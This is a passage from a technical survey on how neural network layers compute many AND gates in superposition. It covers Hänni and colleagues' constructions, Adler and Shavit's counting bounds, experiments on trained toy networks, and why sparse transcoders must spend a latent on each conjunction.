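A layer built for pairs also contains the ANDs of three features, if enough neurons read all three. Average the neurons that read a, b and c, with the bias still at −1, and call the result T. Ignoring interference, T is 0, 0, 1 or 2 when none, one, two or three of the features are present. The sum of the three pairwise ANDs is 0, 0, 1 or 3. Therefore

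AND(a, b, c) = AND(a, b) + AND(a, c) + AND(b, c) − T

In the worked example, about ten neurons read any given three features, so the reading is noisy, and the errors from all four terms add up.

ANDs of different sizes are enough to build any Boolean function of a few features. For example, "a and b but not c" equals AND(a, b) − AND(a, b, c). Hänni and colleagues use this to fit a small circuit into one layer. In a circuit with L steps of two-input gates, an output can depend on up to 2ᴸ inputs, so the layer needs a separate block of neurons for each size of AND from 2 to 2ᴸ. The width grows exponentially with the depth of the circuit. A ten-step circuit would need 1,023 blocks, so using several layers makes more sense.

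### Inputs in superposition

So far each feature has had its own input coordinate, but in a transformer the features overlap. Hänni and colleagues handle this by setting each neuron's weight vector to the sum of the read-off vectors of the features in its subset. The neuron's input is then the number of those features that are present, minus 1, plus interference. If the interference is small, the layer behaves almost as before. They prove that a width of about √m/ε² is enough, again ignoring powers of log m, when the input also has d dimensions.

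This is much more than the polylogarithmic width for separate inputs because each neuron reads many features at once. Two random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so each present feature adds a false signal of about that size through each of the roughly p·m features that a neuron reads. These signals have random signs, so their total for each present feature is about √(p·m/d). With m = 100,000 features, d = 10,000 dimensions, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.1, a neuron reads about 10,000 features, and the total is about √(10,000/10,000) = 1. The noise from one unrelated feature is as large as the signal from a feature that the neuron is supposed to read, so the threshold no longer detects pairs.

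This estimate casts doubt on the proof of the √m width. Since p can't be much smaller than 1/√d without leaving pairs with no neurons, the noise stays small only if m is below d^(3/2), or equivalently if d is above m^(2/3). At d = √m the noise would grow as m^(1/8). The proof sketch covers this step with a remark that careful tracking of the errors gives √m, but it is hard to see how its construction could achieve that. The theorem could still be true by a different argument. Hänni and colleagues also claim, from a result about layers with random weights, that a layer of width d can handle any number of features up to a fixed power of d.

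### Repeated layers and the exponent 2/3

The paper's abstract and the caption of its first figure give another width for the one-layer task, m^(2/3). In the body, however, the one-layer theorem has √m, and the exponent 2/3 appears only in a result about many layers in sequence. There, each layer's output has errors that the next layer takes as input. Hänni and colleagues note that the error could grow exponentially with depth, so they put an error-correction layer after every AND layer.

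An error-correction layer produces a cleaner encoding of the same features without computing new gates. It assigns each feature a random set of about √(d/s) neuron positions, with a random sign (+1 or −1) at each. Each position sums the signed readings of its assigned features. Features are 0 or 1, so the sum would be a whole number if the readings were exact. The layer rounds the sum to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase-shaped function made of several ReLUs. This removes any error below 1/3.

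Rounding fails when too many small errors collect at one position. For fixed s, about m/√d features share each position. If each reading has an error of about 1/√d, the combined error is about √(m/√d)/√d. This stays below 1/3 only if m is at most about d^(3/2), so the width d must be at least about m^(2/3). The noise estimate for a single layer with overlapping inputs uses the same arithmetic, so the one-layer construction also seems to work at width m^(2/3), although the paper derives this width only for repeated layers.

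The full result is that a network of width about m^(2/3)·s² and depth 2L can compute a circuit with L steps of m gates each, on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which the circuit stays sparse. The survey describes the supporting argument as a proof sketch backed by draft material, so the 2/3 exponent is less certain than the basic U-AND theorem.

The letter m also means different things in the two results. In U-AND, it is the number of input features, and there are about m²/2 gates. In the repeated-layer result, it is the number of gates at each step, which are a chosen set and not every possible pair. If a layer had to pass all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features to the next layer, m would be 499,500 and m^(2/3) would be about 6,300, more than the original 1,000 features. Making every pair readable therefore takes far fewer neurons than writing every pair out as a new feature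 that later layers can use.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, also interpret the m^(2/3) result as applying to many layers with superposed inputs. They prove a lower bound on the width of networks that compute chosen sets of ANDs, and an early version of the all-pairs scheme uses fewer neurons than that bound. They explain that the results are consistent because in that scheme only the neurons are in superposition, while each input and output has its own coordinate.

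## Limits on sharing neurons, and what trained networks do

A network can represent far more features than it can compute, as Adler and Shavit show for pairwise ANDs. If only a few features are present at a time, on the order of log m′ neurons are enough to represent m′ features. But a network that must be able to compute any chosen list of m′ pairwise ANDs needs on the order of m′ log m′ parameters and √(m′ log m′) neurons. So n neurons can represent exponentially many features but compute at most about n²/log n pairwise ANDs.

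### The counting argument

Adler and Shavit get their bound by counting tasks. If only an architecture's parameters determine which task it does, different tasks need different parameter settings. An architecture that can do N tasks therefore needs about log₂N bits of parameters for almost all of them.

If a layer must output the ANDs of 1,000 pairs of features in a given order, with one output position per pair, there are 1,000! possible orders. Telling them apart takes about 8,500 bits, or 8.5 bits per gate. A million gates take about 18.5 million bits, or 18.5 bits per gate. The number of bits per gate grows like log m′ because the parameters must record which of the m′ pairs feeds each output.

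The bound on neurons follows if the weight matrices are square, with one row and one column per neuron. With 8-bit weights, the matrix must be at least 33 neurons wide for 1,000 gates and about 1,520 wide for a million. The argument makes no assumption about the activation function or the wiring, and it doesn't show that networks this small exist.

A network that makes some mistakes needs almost as many bits. Adler and Shavit prove this using one test input per pair, with only that pair present. On most other inputs every AND is 0, so a network that always outputs 0 would score well. If a network may fail on 10% of the test inputs, the same network could be accurate enough for two orders that differ on only a few of them. But at least 800! of the 1,000! orders differ from one another on more than 20% of the test inputs, so each of these needs a different network. Distinguishing them takes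 about 6,600 bits.

### Why the all-pairs layer escapes the bound

The random-subset layer makes all m(m − 1)/2 ANDs readable with a width that grows only as a power of log m, far below the square root of the number of gates. This is consistent with the bound, which applies to a family of tasks and gives no minimum for any single task, such as computing the AND of every pair. Adler and Shavit also prove a weaker bound for lists whose order doesn't matter, where the parameters only have to record which pairs are on the list. Recording which half of all possible pairs is on the list takes about one bit per possible pair. If the list contains every pair, it takes no bits, because there is only one such list.

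The all-pairs theorem also counts only neurons, not the numbers in the read-off vectors. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, the read-off vectors for all 499,500 pairs contain about five billion numbers, more than enough to hold the bits that the counting argument requires. Adler and Shavit's square matrices rule out such a large readout, because the outputs have to fit into the same n dimensions as the neurons.

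A trained language model also computes just one function, so strictly speaking the bound applies to its architecture before training. Adler and Shavit suggest that training one architecture on differently shuffled text might produce enough different functions to extend the bound to language models, but they don't prove it.

### Nearly reaching the bound

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes any list of m′ ANDs with about √m′ · log m′ neurons, a factor of √(log m′) above the minimum. It gives each gate a small random set of neurons, called an output channel, whereas the random-subset layer gives each feature a set and reads out a pair from the neurons where the two sets overlap. For the "Michael Jordan" gate, the weights send both names to the same neurons, each of which computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and the next matrix averages their outputs. Different gates' sets overlap,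 which adds noise, but averaging and thresholding remove it, so the final outputs are exact. The network needs more than one layer of ReLUs, but the number of layers doesn't grow with the number of gates.

Output channels work badly for a feature that appears in many gates, because such a feature has to feed many sets of neurons and adds noise to all of them. For example, "Michael" begins many names, while a rare surname might occur in only one. Adler and Shavit therefore treat features differently depending on whether they appear in more than m′^(1/4) gates, which is about 32 when there are a million gates. Gates that combine a common feature with a rare one are the hardest case and need an extra detector for inputs where two common features are present at once.

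The construction depends heavily on sparsity. The basic version assumes that at most two features are present. Allowing v features multiplies the number of neurons needed by about v·2ᵛ·log m, and for ten features v·2ᵛ alone is about 10,000. Some sparsity assumption is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit report that sharing neurons even slightly in a single layer without a sparsity assumption would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, which is widely assumed in complexity theory.

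Similar limits apply to computations larger than a gate. Suppose a large network contains many small networks, only a few of which run on any input. Each small network takes a certain number of bits to specify, so the large network's parameter count limits how many fit. If each small network needed its own neurons, the limit would be the neuron count, which is much lower. Doubling the number of neurons and the width of the residual stream quadruples the number of weights, so roughly four times as many small networks can fit. One construction comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit by copying each small network's neurons onto many shared neurons and averaging the copies. The noise from sharing neurons stays small within one layer, but in the original version it appears to build up too quickly over many layers.

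### Networks trained on all pairs

Newgas found the dense circuit by training a layer of ReLU neurons together with a linear readout on the all-pairs task, usually with 1,000 neurons for 4,950 gates. Most pairs are absent on most inputs, so the loss gave equal weight to the cases where neither, one or both members of a pair were present.

Unlike in the random-subset layer, where most weights are zero, each neuron's weights in the trained networks took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. There was no visible pattern in which features got which value. For any pair of features, the neurons fall into four groups according to their weights on the two features. The table gives each group's output with a bias of 0.05 and no other features present. The last column is the weight that the readout puts on each group's average.

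| Weights on a and b | Share of neurons | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | Interaction term | Readout weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both positive | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 | +4 |
| a positive, b negative | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −4 |
| a negative, b positive | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.10 | −4 |
| both negative | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.05 | +4 |

The weighted sum is 0, 0, 0 and 1 across the four cases, which is the AND of a and b. Without interference, the neurons with positive weights on both features are on in all four cases, so they contribute nothing to the interaction term. That term comes from the neurons that one or both features switch off. The positive-weight neurons are still needed to cancel the separate effects of a and b.

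The networks learned this circuit even when the layer had at least as many neurons as gates and could have computed every gate without error by giving each pair its own neuron. One likely reason is weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, which favors many small weights over a few large ones.

Newgas also argues that the dense circuit is more accurate, because the variance of its readings scales as s²/d, compared with roughly s/(√d · log²m) for random subsets. The dense circuit would then be better when s is below about √d/log²m. But for the trained networks that threshold is only about 1.5 if the constants are 1, and three features were present. The comparison also leaves out the average false signal, which is the random-subset layer's main error and which the dense readout mostly cancels. The formula is therefore weak evidence for why training preferred the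 dense circuit, and Newgas acknowledges that the analysis isn't rigorous.

The circuit stops working when too many features are present. When about ten or more of the 100 features are present, some networks, especially those with few neurons, output roughly 0.4(a + b), which has no interaction term. In other networks, training changed only the readout and left the first layer's weights at their random starting values.

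### Networks trained on a chosen list

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks on a task closer to the chosen lists in the counting argument. Their main example has 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output. The inputs are divided into eight fixed pairs, and the output should be 1 if both inputs in any pair are present.

The trained network used output channels. The two members of a pair had nearly identical weights on the neurons that push the output up. Three of the pairs used six, four and five neurons, with some neurons in common. One neuron responded to four different pairs. If one feature from each of two pairs is present, the two features together activate only the few neurons that their pairs share, so the total is small. Other neurons push the output down when one member of a pair is present without its partner.

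Sixteen neurons are more than enough to give each of the eight pairs its own, but the pairs shared neurons in the trained network, as they did in Newgas's networks. Adler and colleagues suggest a different reason, that training is more likely to end up with overlapping sets of neurons because there are many more ways to arrange them than separate sets. They say this hypothesis still needs evidence.

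The learned structure was regular enough to read from the weights. For each input, Adler and colleagues found the other input whose column of weights was most similar, ignoring signs. With enough training data, this method recovered the full list of pairs almost every time.

A harder version of the task used ANDs of four features, with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Errors began when the number of gates reached roughly the number of neurons, so these networks weren't really computing more gates than they had neurons. Adler and colleagues explain this limit by counting the neurons that can help detect each gate. A neuron helps if its weights on all four of the gate's features are positive, but about half of its weights must be negative for it to distinguish four features of one gate from four features of different gates. With 32 inputs, 32 neurons and 32 gates, this leaves only about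 two useful neurons per gate, and the trained networks had about that many. Adler and colleagues say that networks can handle many more gates when each gate has only two features.

The two sets of experiments fit Adler and Shavit's distinction between common and rare features. No network learned a separate channel for each gate in the all-pairs task, where each feature takes part in 99 gates, but the network did learn channels for the chosen list, where each feature takes part in one. The tasks differ in other ways too, since Adler and colleagues' network only had to report whether at least one pair was present and so never had to keep the gates separate.

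### The dispute over compressed computation

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model that seemed to share neurons in a simpler task. Each of 100 inputs is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, and the network has to output the ReLU of each input using only 50 neurons. A network that computes 50 of these functions perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an average loss of 0.0833 per feature. The trained network had a lower loss, which suggested that each of its neurons helped compute several functions.

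*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the gain to a side effect of the architecture. The inputs travel along random directions that overlap slightly, so a little of every input leaks into the others, and the neurons can lower the loss by correcting this leakage. Without the leakage, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat a loss of 0.0833. When a network that had learned with the leakage continued training without it, its loss immediately returned to 0.0833. The gain also grew with the amount of leakage, up to a point.

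The solution a network learns depends on the loss function. Ferreira da Silva (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. One error of 1 adds as much to a squared loss as 100 errors of 0.1, and as much to a fourth-power loss as 10,000 of them. Ignoring half of the functions therefore adds much more to the fourth-power loss than making small errors on all of them. According to the summary in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), the network trained this way gives each feature a small set of neurons and recovers the values with a linear readout. Ferreira da Silva found that the trained network still outperforms hand-designed versions of this solution, so part of how it works remains unexplained.

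The two findings are compatible, and Stefan Heimersheim worked on both papers. Together, the findings suggest that networks can learn to share neurons, but that a low loss alone doesn't show that a network has done so. The task involves no AND gates, so the results are only indirect evidence about them.

### Readable is not the same as used

These experiments all trained the network to produce the outputs it computed. But Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer can make every pairwise AND readable without training. They draw the input weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and set every bias to zero. A width of about 1/ε², up to powers of log m, is then enough to read each AND to within ε.

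To read the AND of a and b, the readout adds up the neurons whose weights on a and b have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other feature is present:

- If both a and b are present, the same-sign neurons output 0.80 on average and the opposite-sign neurons 0.33, because weights with the same sign reinforce each other.
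- If only one is present, both groups output 0.40 on average, and the difference is zero.
- If neither is present, every neuron outputs 0.

Dividing the difference by 0.47 therefore gives the AND. Random variation between neurons adds a typical error of 0.035 in a layer of 10,000 neurons, by a rough estimate.

The divisor has to change with the number of features present. The difference between the groups is 0.47 when only a and b are present but about 0.16 when ten features are, so a readout scaled for ten features gives nearly 3 instead of 1 with only a and b. The proof sketch uses a single scale, so it seems to work only for inputs that all have the same number of features.

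Newgas tested the idea by freezing the first layer at random values and training only the readout. The readout weights showed a similar pattern, and the loss was higher by only a constant factor. A network can therefore do most of what the dense circuit does without learning any input weights.

This also fits the counting argument. Random weights contain no information about which gates matter, so making every AND readable uses none of the m′ log m′ bits. Those bits specify the weights that select particular gates and route their outputs. A model uses the AND of a and b only if its output weights, or a later part of the network, pick out that combination.

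Hänni and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for Marks's finding about XOR probes in language models. If a layer makes the AND of two concepts readable, their XOR is readable too, even if the model doesn't use either. They didn't test the explanation in a language model.

Marks was concerned that readable XORs would make probes unreliable. If a probe for a is trained only on text where b is absent, a and a XOR b are identical on that text, so the probe could learn either, but they are opposites when b is present. Newgas calculates that in the dense circuit, reading out the XOR takes weights about 2.4 times as large as reading out a, if the weights on the four groups are compared as vectors. Probe training usually penalizes large weights, so it should favor a, which may be why probes often generalize.

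A successful probe for an AND is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it. Even if the probe is accurate enough to show that a nonlinear step happened, random weights could have produced that step. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* places probing near the bottom of its scale of evidence and puts at the top studies that change a feature inside the network and measure how the network's behavior changes. Hänni and colleagues give a similar caution about sparse autoencoders, since the model may never use some of the features that the autoencoders find.

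## Why a sparse replacement must spend a latent on each AND or get it wrong

A layer can spread one gate over thousands of neurons and use each neuron for thousands of gates. A transcoder has to reproduce the same outputs with few active latents that each have one meaning, which leaves little room for sharing. The argument has four premises:

- The layer writes a different output for each of K pairs of features, and writes it only when both features of the pair are present.
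- Each latent applies one nonlinearity to one linear read of the input and writes along one output direction.
- Each latent has one meaning, so it acts as a gate for at most one pair.
- Few latents are active on any one token.

If all four hold, a correct transcoder has at least K latents. A transcoder with fewer must either use some latents for several pairs or get some gates wrong.

### One output direction per latent

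The interaction term makes the argument exact. Let v_k be the interaction term of the layer's output on pair k. It is a vector, such as the part of the "basketball" output that appears only with the full name. Latent j's activation also has an interaction term on pair k, a single number i_jk. The transcoder multiplies each decoder direction d_j by its latent's activation and adds the results, so its own interaction term on pair k is

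Σ_j i_jk · d_j

In a correct transcoder this sum equals v_k for every pair. Since v_k isn't zero, at least one latent must have a nonzero interaction term on pair k. A latent with one meaning can do this for only one pair, so K pairs take at least K latents.

Suppose one latent is a gate for both "Michael Jordan" and "Wayne Gretzky". It writes multiples of the same direction for both, although the correct outputs are basketball and hockey. Other latents have to supply the difference, and they must also be gates, because a latent that responds to only a first or last name contributes no interaction term. This is true of any activation function that acts on a single read, including JumpReLU.

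For small K, sharing latents between gates wouldn't save any, even if a latent could have several meanings. If no v_k is a linear combination of the others, a transcoder needs at least K decoder directions to produce them all. GPT-2 small has a 768-dimensional residual stream, so up to 768 gates can have linearly independent outputs. The premise that each latent has a single meaning matters only above that number, where a transcoder could in principle cover K gates with fewer than K latents.

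### Earlier versions of the argument

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) makes a similar argument about sparse autoencoders, whose decoders also only add directions. An autoencoder can give "Starbucks" its own latent, which hides that the name has two parts. Or it can use separate latents for "star" and "coffee", which can't distinguish the company from a text that happens to mention both. The paper doesn't discuss latents that serve several names. Its example also concerns what the activations contain, while a transcoder has to produce the combined output from an input that may contain only the parts.

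*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, makes this argument about transcoders. In Anthropic's earlier circuit work, transcoders had broken addition into "lookup table" latents for single facts, such as that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5. Lindsey and colleagues expect that capturing all of a model's computation this way would take an "astronomical" number of latents and many more parameters than the model has. Their note is a preliminary update and gives no calculation. The number of latents and parameters needed depends on how many gates a layer has and how often each one is on.

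### The cost of a latent for every pair

Suppose there are 1,000 features, each independently present on 1% of tokens, so that a typical token has about ten. They form 499,500 pairs, and each pair occurs together on one token in 10,000, so about 50 pairs are active at a time. A transcoder with a latent for every pair would therefore have 499,500 latents and an L0 of about 50 from the gates alone. That L0 is ordinary, since one of the open Gemma transcoders has an L0 of 47, but the number of latents is nearly twice that transcoder's width.

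If ten features are present on average, about 50 pairs are active, whether there are 1,000 features to choose from or a million. With twenty present, about 200 pairs are active. The number of latents, however, quadruples each time the total number of features doubles.

Each latent can also take thousands of parameters. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The transcoder for one layer had 98,304 latents and 604 million parameters, or about 6,100 parameters per latent. At that rate, the 499,500 latents needed to replace one layer's gates on 1,000 features would take about 3.1 billion parameters, roughly as many as the whole model has.

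Real features differ in frequency, which helps. Suppose a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words. Then the most common tenth of the 499,500 pairs accounts for about 86% of all the times that a pair is active. A transcoder with about 50,000 latents could therefore handle most occurrences correctly while lacking 90% of the gates. Its average error would look good, and the missing gates would cause errors only on rare combinations.

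### The cost of sharing

Spreading each gate over several shared latents reduces the width but raises L0. When ten features are present, 45 latents are active in a transcoder with one latent per pair, compared with about 2,640 neurons in the random-subset layer. A replacement that copied the random-subset scheme, or the dense circuit that Newgas found, would be about as hard to interpret as the original layer.

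Using a few shared latents runs into a different problem. A latent that fires for two separate pairs must also fire for some mixture of them. Let t be the latent's threshold and w its weights on the four names in "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan". If the latent fires on both full names, then

w_Michael + w_Jordan > t and w_Tim + w_Duncan > t

so the four weights add up to more than 2t. But the same four weights are also the total for "Michael Duncan" plus the total for "Tim Jordan". At least one of those totals must then exceed t, and the latent fires on that name too. A plain sum can't tell these names apart, and putting a threshold on it doesn't fix this for both names at once.

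The number of errors grows as the latent covers more names. Suppose a single "basketball" latent fires for 100 players, no two of whom share a first name or a surname. Each of the 4,950 pairs of players gives at least one wrong name that activates the latent. If the latent gives every name the same weight, it fires on all 9,900 wrong combinations. Other latents could cancel the false outputs, but they would also have to be active on those names, and none would have a simple meaning.

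The limit on active latents also restricts how much sharing can help. Oldfield and colleagues point out that a transcoder's output must lie in the span of its active latents' decoder directions. If 45 gates with independent outputs are on and only 32 latents can be active, the transcoder has to leave some gates out or use latents that write the combined output of several gates.

### The cost of leaving the gate out

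A transcoder can also have no latent for the pair and let the latents for the two single features approximate its output. This costs no additional active latents if those latents are already on. How well it works depends on how common the features are. Let a and b be independent features, each present with probability p. Their AND is the product ab, which can be rewritten as

ab = p·a + p·b − p² + (a − p)(b − p)

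The last term averages zero and is uncorrelated with both a and b, so no affine function of a and b can predict any of it. The rest, p·a + p·b − p², is therefore the best additive fit. The AND has variance p²(1 − p²) and the last term has variance p²(1 − p)². The fraction of the variance that the additive fit explains is

1 − (1 − p)/(1 + p) = 2p/(1 + p)

| Features | Variance explained | Output with both present | Output with one present |
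|---|---|---|---|
| independent, each on 50% of tokens | 67% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| independent, each on 10% of tokens | 18% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| independent, each on 1% of tokens | 2% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| each on 1% of tokens, together on 0.5% | 67% | 0.67 | 0.33 |

For rare independent features, the additive fit is almost zero. When both features are present, the transcoder produces about 2% of the gate's output, so it lacks the gate.

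Words in real text are not independent. In the last row of the table, half of the occurrences of each word come with the other, and the best additive fit again explains 67% of the variance. This could look like a good replacement by average error, but it writes "basketball" at a third of full strength after "Michael" with any other surname, and at only two thirds after the full name. The more often two words occur together, the smaller the average error and the harder it is to notice the missing gate.

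### When a gate's latent pays for itself

Training doesn't choose between these options by their faithfulness to the layer. It compares the error that a latent removes with the penalty for using it. Suppose the loss on each token is the squared error plus λ for every active latent, which is roughly what the tanh penalty in recent transcoders approximates. Let a gate write an output v and be on for a fraction f of tokens. Without its own latent, the gate adds f·‖v‖² to the average error. With one, it adds f·λ to the average penalty. The latent is worth having when

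‖v‖² > λ

The frequency f cancels because the latent adds no penalty while it is off, so a gate that is on once in a million tokens meets this condition as easily as one that is on once in a hundred. The additive fit removes part of the error without adding any penalty, so the condition becomes ‖v‖² > λ/(1 − p)². This raises the threshold by only 2% for rare features with p = 0.01, but makes it four times as high at p = 0.5.

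The penalty therefore drops weak gates, however common they are. Suppose λ is 1 and 50 gates are on, each with a squared output of 0.5. None of them justifies a latent, yet if their outputs are at right angles, together they have a squared output of 25. A sparse replacement for a layer that computes many weak gates at once would lose most of them. TopK transcoders have no λ, but each latent that becomes active displaces another, so the weakest active latent sets a similar threshold.

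Rare gates disappear because the transcoder has a limited number of latents. Each latent reduces the average loss by f·(‖v‖² − λ), so when there are too few latents for all the gates, the loss is lowest if the transcoder keeps the gates with the largest values of this product. If two gates write equally strong outputs and one is on 100 times as often, its latent reduces the loss 100 times as much.

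The amount of training text sets a similar limit. Oldfield and colleagues trained each of their layers on 480 million tokens. Two independent features that each appear on 0.01% of tokens would occur together about five times in that text, which is probably too few to train a latent for the pair even if one is available.

If width were the only obstacle, wider transcoders should keep adding gates that the layer really computes, and separate training runs should find mostly the same ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared runs from different random starting points. They found that 9,800 of about 32,000 latents had a close match in another run, but widening the transcoder to about a million latents raised that number only to 22,000. The layer may have so many gates of similar value that each run learns a different sample, or most of the extra latents may not correspond to gates. The comparison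 can't distinguish these explanations, but if the second is right, a latent for each pair is a poor description of what wide transcoders learn.

### Pairs that can share a latent

The argument assumes that every pair needs its own latent, but some groups of pairs don't. Take two features a₁ and a₂ that never occur together, and two others, b₁ and b₂, that never occur together either. The latent

ReLU(a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ − 1)

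outputs 1 when one of the a's and one of the b's are present, and 0 when only one feature is. It is therefore a correct gate for all four pairs, as long as the layer writes the same output for each. It also has a single meaning, "one of the a's together with one of the b's".

Such a group can be large. A latent that detects dates could read 12 features for the month in the previous word and 31 for the day number in the current token, covering 372 pairs with 43 features. If the layer also writes something special for July 4, a second latent can add that output. The transcoder then needs one latent for the group and one for each exception, so K should count groups and exceptions instead of pairs.

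The features within each group must be mutually exclusive because a linear read can only add them. If a₁ and a₂ are both present without either b, the latent's input is 2 − 1 and it outputs 1, although the gate should be off. Reading "a₁ or a₂" correctly would take another nonlinearity. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) proves that a single ReLU unit can compute the AND of any number of inputs but not the OR of two or more. To compute an OR, the unit would have to output 1 with either input alone and with both. Because a ReLU unit is linear wherever it is on, this would require zero weight on both inputs, and the unit would then also output 1 with no input.

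A token can't be both "March" and "April", so words at a single position exclude one another. Features of the wider text can often occur together, since a passage can be about both law and medicine. Grouping is therefore likely to work better for phrases than for combinations of topics.

The layer also has to write the shared output for every combination in the group. The basketball players fail this condition, since "Michael Duncan" is not a player. So do the last digits in addition. Each of the ten possible answers comes from ten of the 100 digit pairs, and two pairs with the same answer never share a digit in the same place. For example, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both end in 5, but the mixtures 6 + 8 and 7 + 9 don't. A latent for both correct pairs would have to fire on at least one of the mixtures, so if each latent has one meaning, the whole table takes 100 latents.

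The layer itself may not use a table. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that transformers represent numbers in a geometric arrangement that lets simple transformations do arithmetic. Suppose the input carried the sum of the two digits as the strength of a single feature, from 0 to 18. A constant and 18 ReLU units with thresholds at 0 through 17 could then produce any output for each sum. On average, nine of these units would be active, and none would represent "6 + 9" specifically. A sparse transcoder would still tend toward the table, because the table has only one active latent per addition. The table would then give the right outputs but the wrong mechanism, because the layer never computed 100 separate ANDs.

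### How many gates a layer has

Perhaps few pairs matter. A layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable, but a transcoder doesn't need to represent those ANDs if the layer's output weights don't write them out. The relevant K is the number of gates whose outputs reach the residual stream, and nobody has counted them in a language model.

The size of an MLP layer limits how many AND gates it can compute, at least when the gates follow no pattern. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and about 4.7 million weights, which hold about 38 million bits at 8 bits per weight. By Adler and Shavit's count, that would be enough to specify about 1.9 million gates if the layer did nothing else. Gates whose input pairs follow a regular pattern take fewer bits to specify, so a layer could compute more of them.

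A transcoder with a latent for each of 1.9 million gates is feasible, since Lindsey and colleagues trained transcoders with about 10 million latents for one layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, at GPT-2's dimensions the transcoder would have about 3 billion parameters, more than 600 times as many as the layer. Identifying one gate takes about 20 bits, while a latent's encoder and decoder directions take about 12,000 bits. A replacement with a latent for each gate is therefore much larger than the layer whenever the layer uses its capacity well. The size isn't necessarily a problem for someone who only wants to read the latents active on one prompt.

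### Relaxing the other premises

A latent can be mostly specific to one pair, responding strongly to it and weakly to many others. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how easily the texts that activate a unit can be told apart from those that activate other units. The neurons of Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder latents on each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the sample covered the full range of activations. A shared latent could therefore look like an AND gate for a single pair if judged only by its top examples, even though its weaker activations would still write to the output on other pairs.

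Some newer replacements don't assume that each unit has one read direction and one output direction. Koromilas and colleagues let the decoder multiply latents together. Lindsey and colleagues, like Oldfield and colleagues, let each unit switch on a whole linear map. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) replaces the latent for each computation with sparse connections between input latents and output latents.

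A unit that turns on for "Michael" could use a linear map to send each surname to a different output, and so cover many names. A map of rank r (one whose outputs span r dimensions) takes about as many parameters as r transcoder latents, so the parameter savings come from reusing the map for many gates. If a layer instead multiplies pairs of latents, giving each pair its own output direction would take as many directions as there are pairs. Koromilas and colleagues avoid this by having all pairs share a small set of interaction directions, which adds only 3% to the autoencoder's parameters on GPT-2 small.

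The results so far are encouraging but don't isolate AND gates. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues' smallest mixture had a lower reconstruction error at the same L0 than transcoders that used 1,024 times as much computation and, by the team's scaling rule, 32 times as many parameters. The transcoders also seemed to stop improving as they grew, although the team warns that poor tuning could be the cause. These results fit the claim that transcoders use their width inefficiently, but missing ANDs are only one possible reason. Koromilas and colleagues found that their product terms improved probe accuracy by about 8% on average, while reconstruction error stayed about the same. The correlation between their interaction weights and how often two latents occur together was only 0.06, so the terms do more than record co-occurrence.

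### Whether the breakdown matters

Some researchers doubt that the choice between combined and separate latents matters. A commenter on *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a LessWrong post about the limits of methods such as sparse autoencoders, argues that a method can break features down differently from the model and still be useful. One co-author replies that the same defence would apply to the layer's original neurons, which also contain all the right information in a different breakdown, and that the whole purpose of the method is to find the breakdown the model uses. The authors also agree with another commenter that standard transcoders have a similar problem. The first commenter grants the point about neurons but answers that latents for "red square" and "red circle" misrepresent nothing. Adding up their effects on later parts of the network gives the effect of "red",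 so a reader can recover one description from the other.

The commenter's recovery works when there is a latent for every combination. With two shapes, "red" is the sum of two latents. With 1,000 surnames, "Michael" is the sum of 1,000 latents, but a transcoder of limited width has latents only for the common full names. Adding those up would give the effect of "Michael" in famous names but miss its effect in the rest.

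## Conjunction latents found in language models

A transcoder latent adds up the contributions of its input features and fires if the total passes a threshold. To find out whether a latent is an AND gate, a researcher can list these contributions and check whether any of them could pass the threshold alone.

### Reading a conjunction from the weights

Let T be the amount that the input features must supply before the latent fires, after allowing for its bias and anything it receives on every token. An upstream latent i contributes

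c_i = z_i · (d_i · e)

This is the product from circuit tracing, with e for the encoder direction of the latent under study. The latent is a conjunction of features 1 and 2 if

c₁ < T, c₂ < T and c₁ + c₂ > T

Suppose T is 5, "Michael" contributes 3 and "Jordan" contributes 4. The latent stays off for either name alone and fires for the full name, which contributes 7. If "Jordan" contributed 6, it would make the latent fire by itself, and adding "Michael" would only make it fire more strongly.

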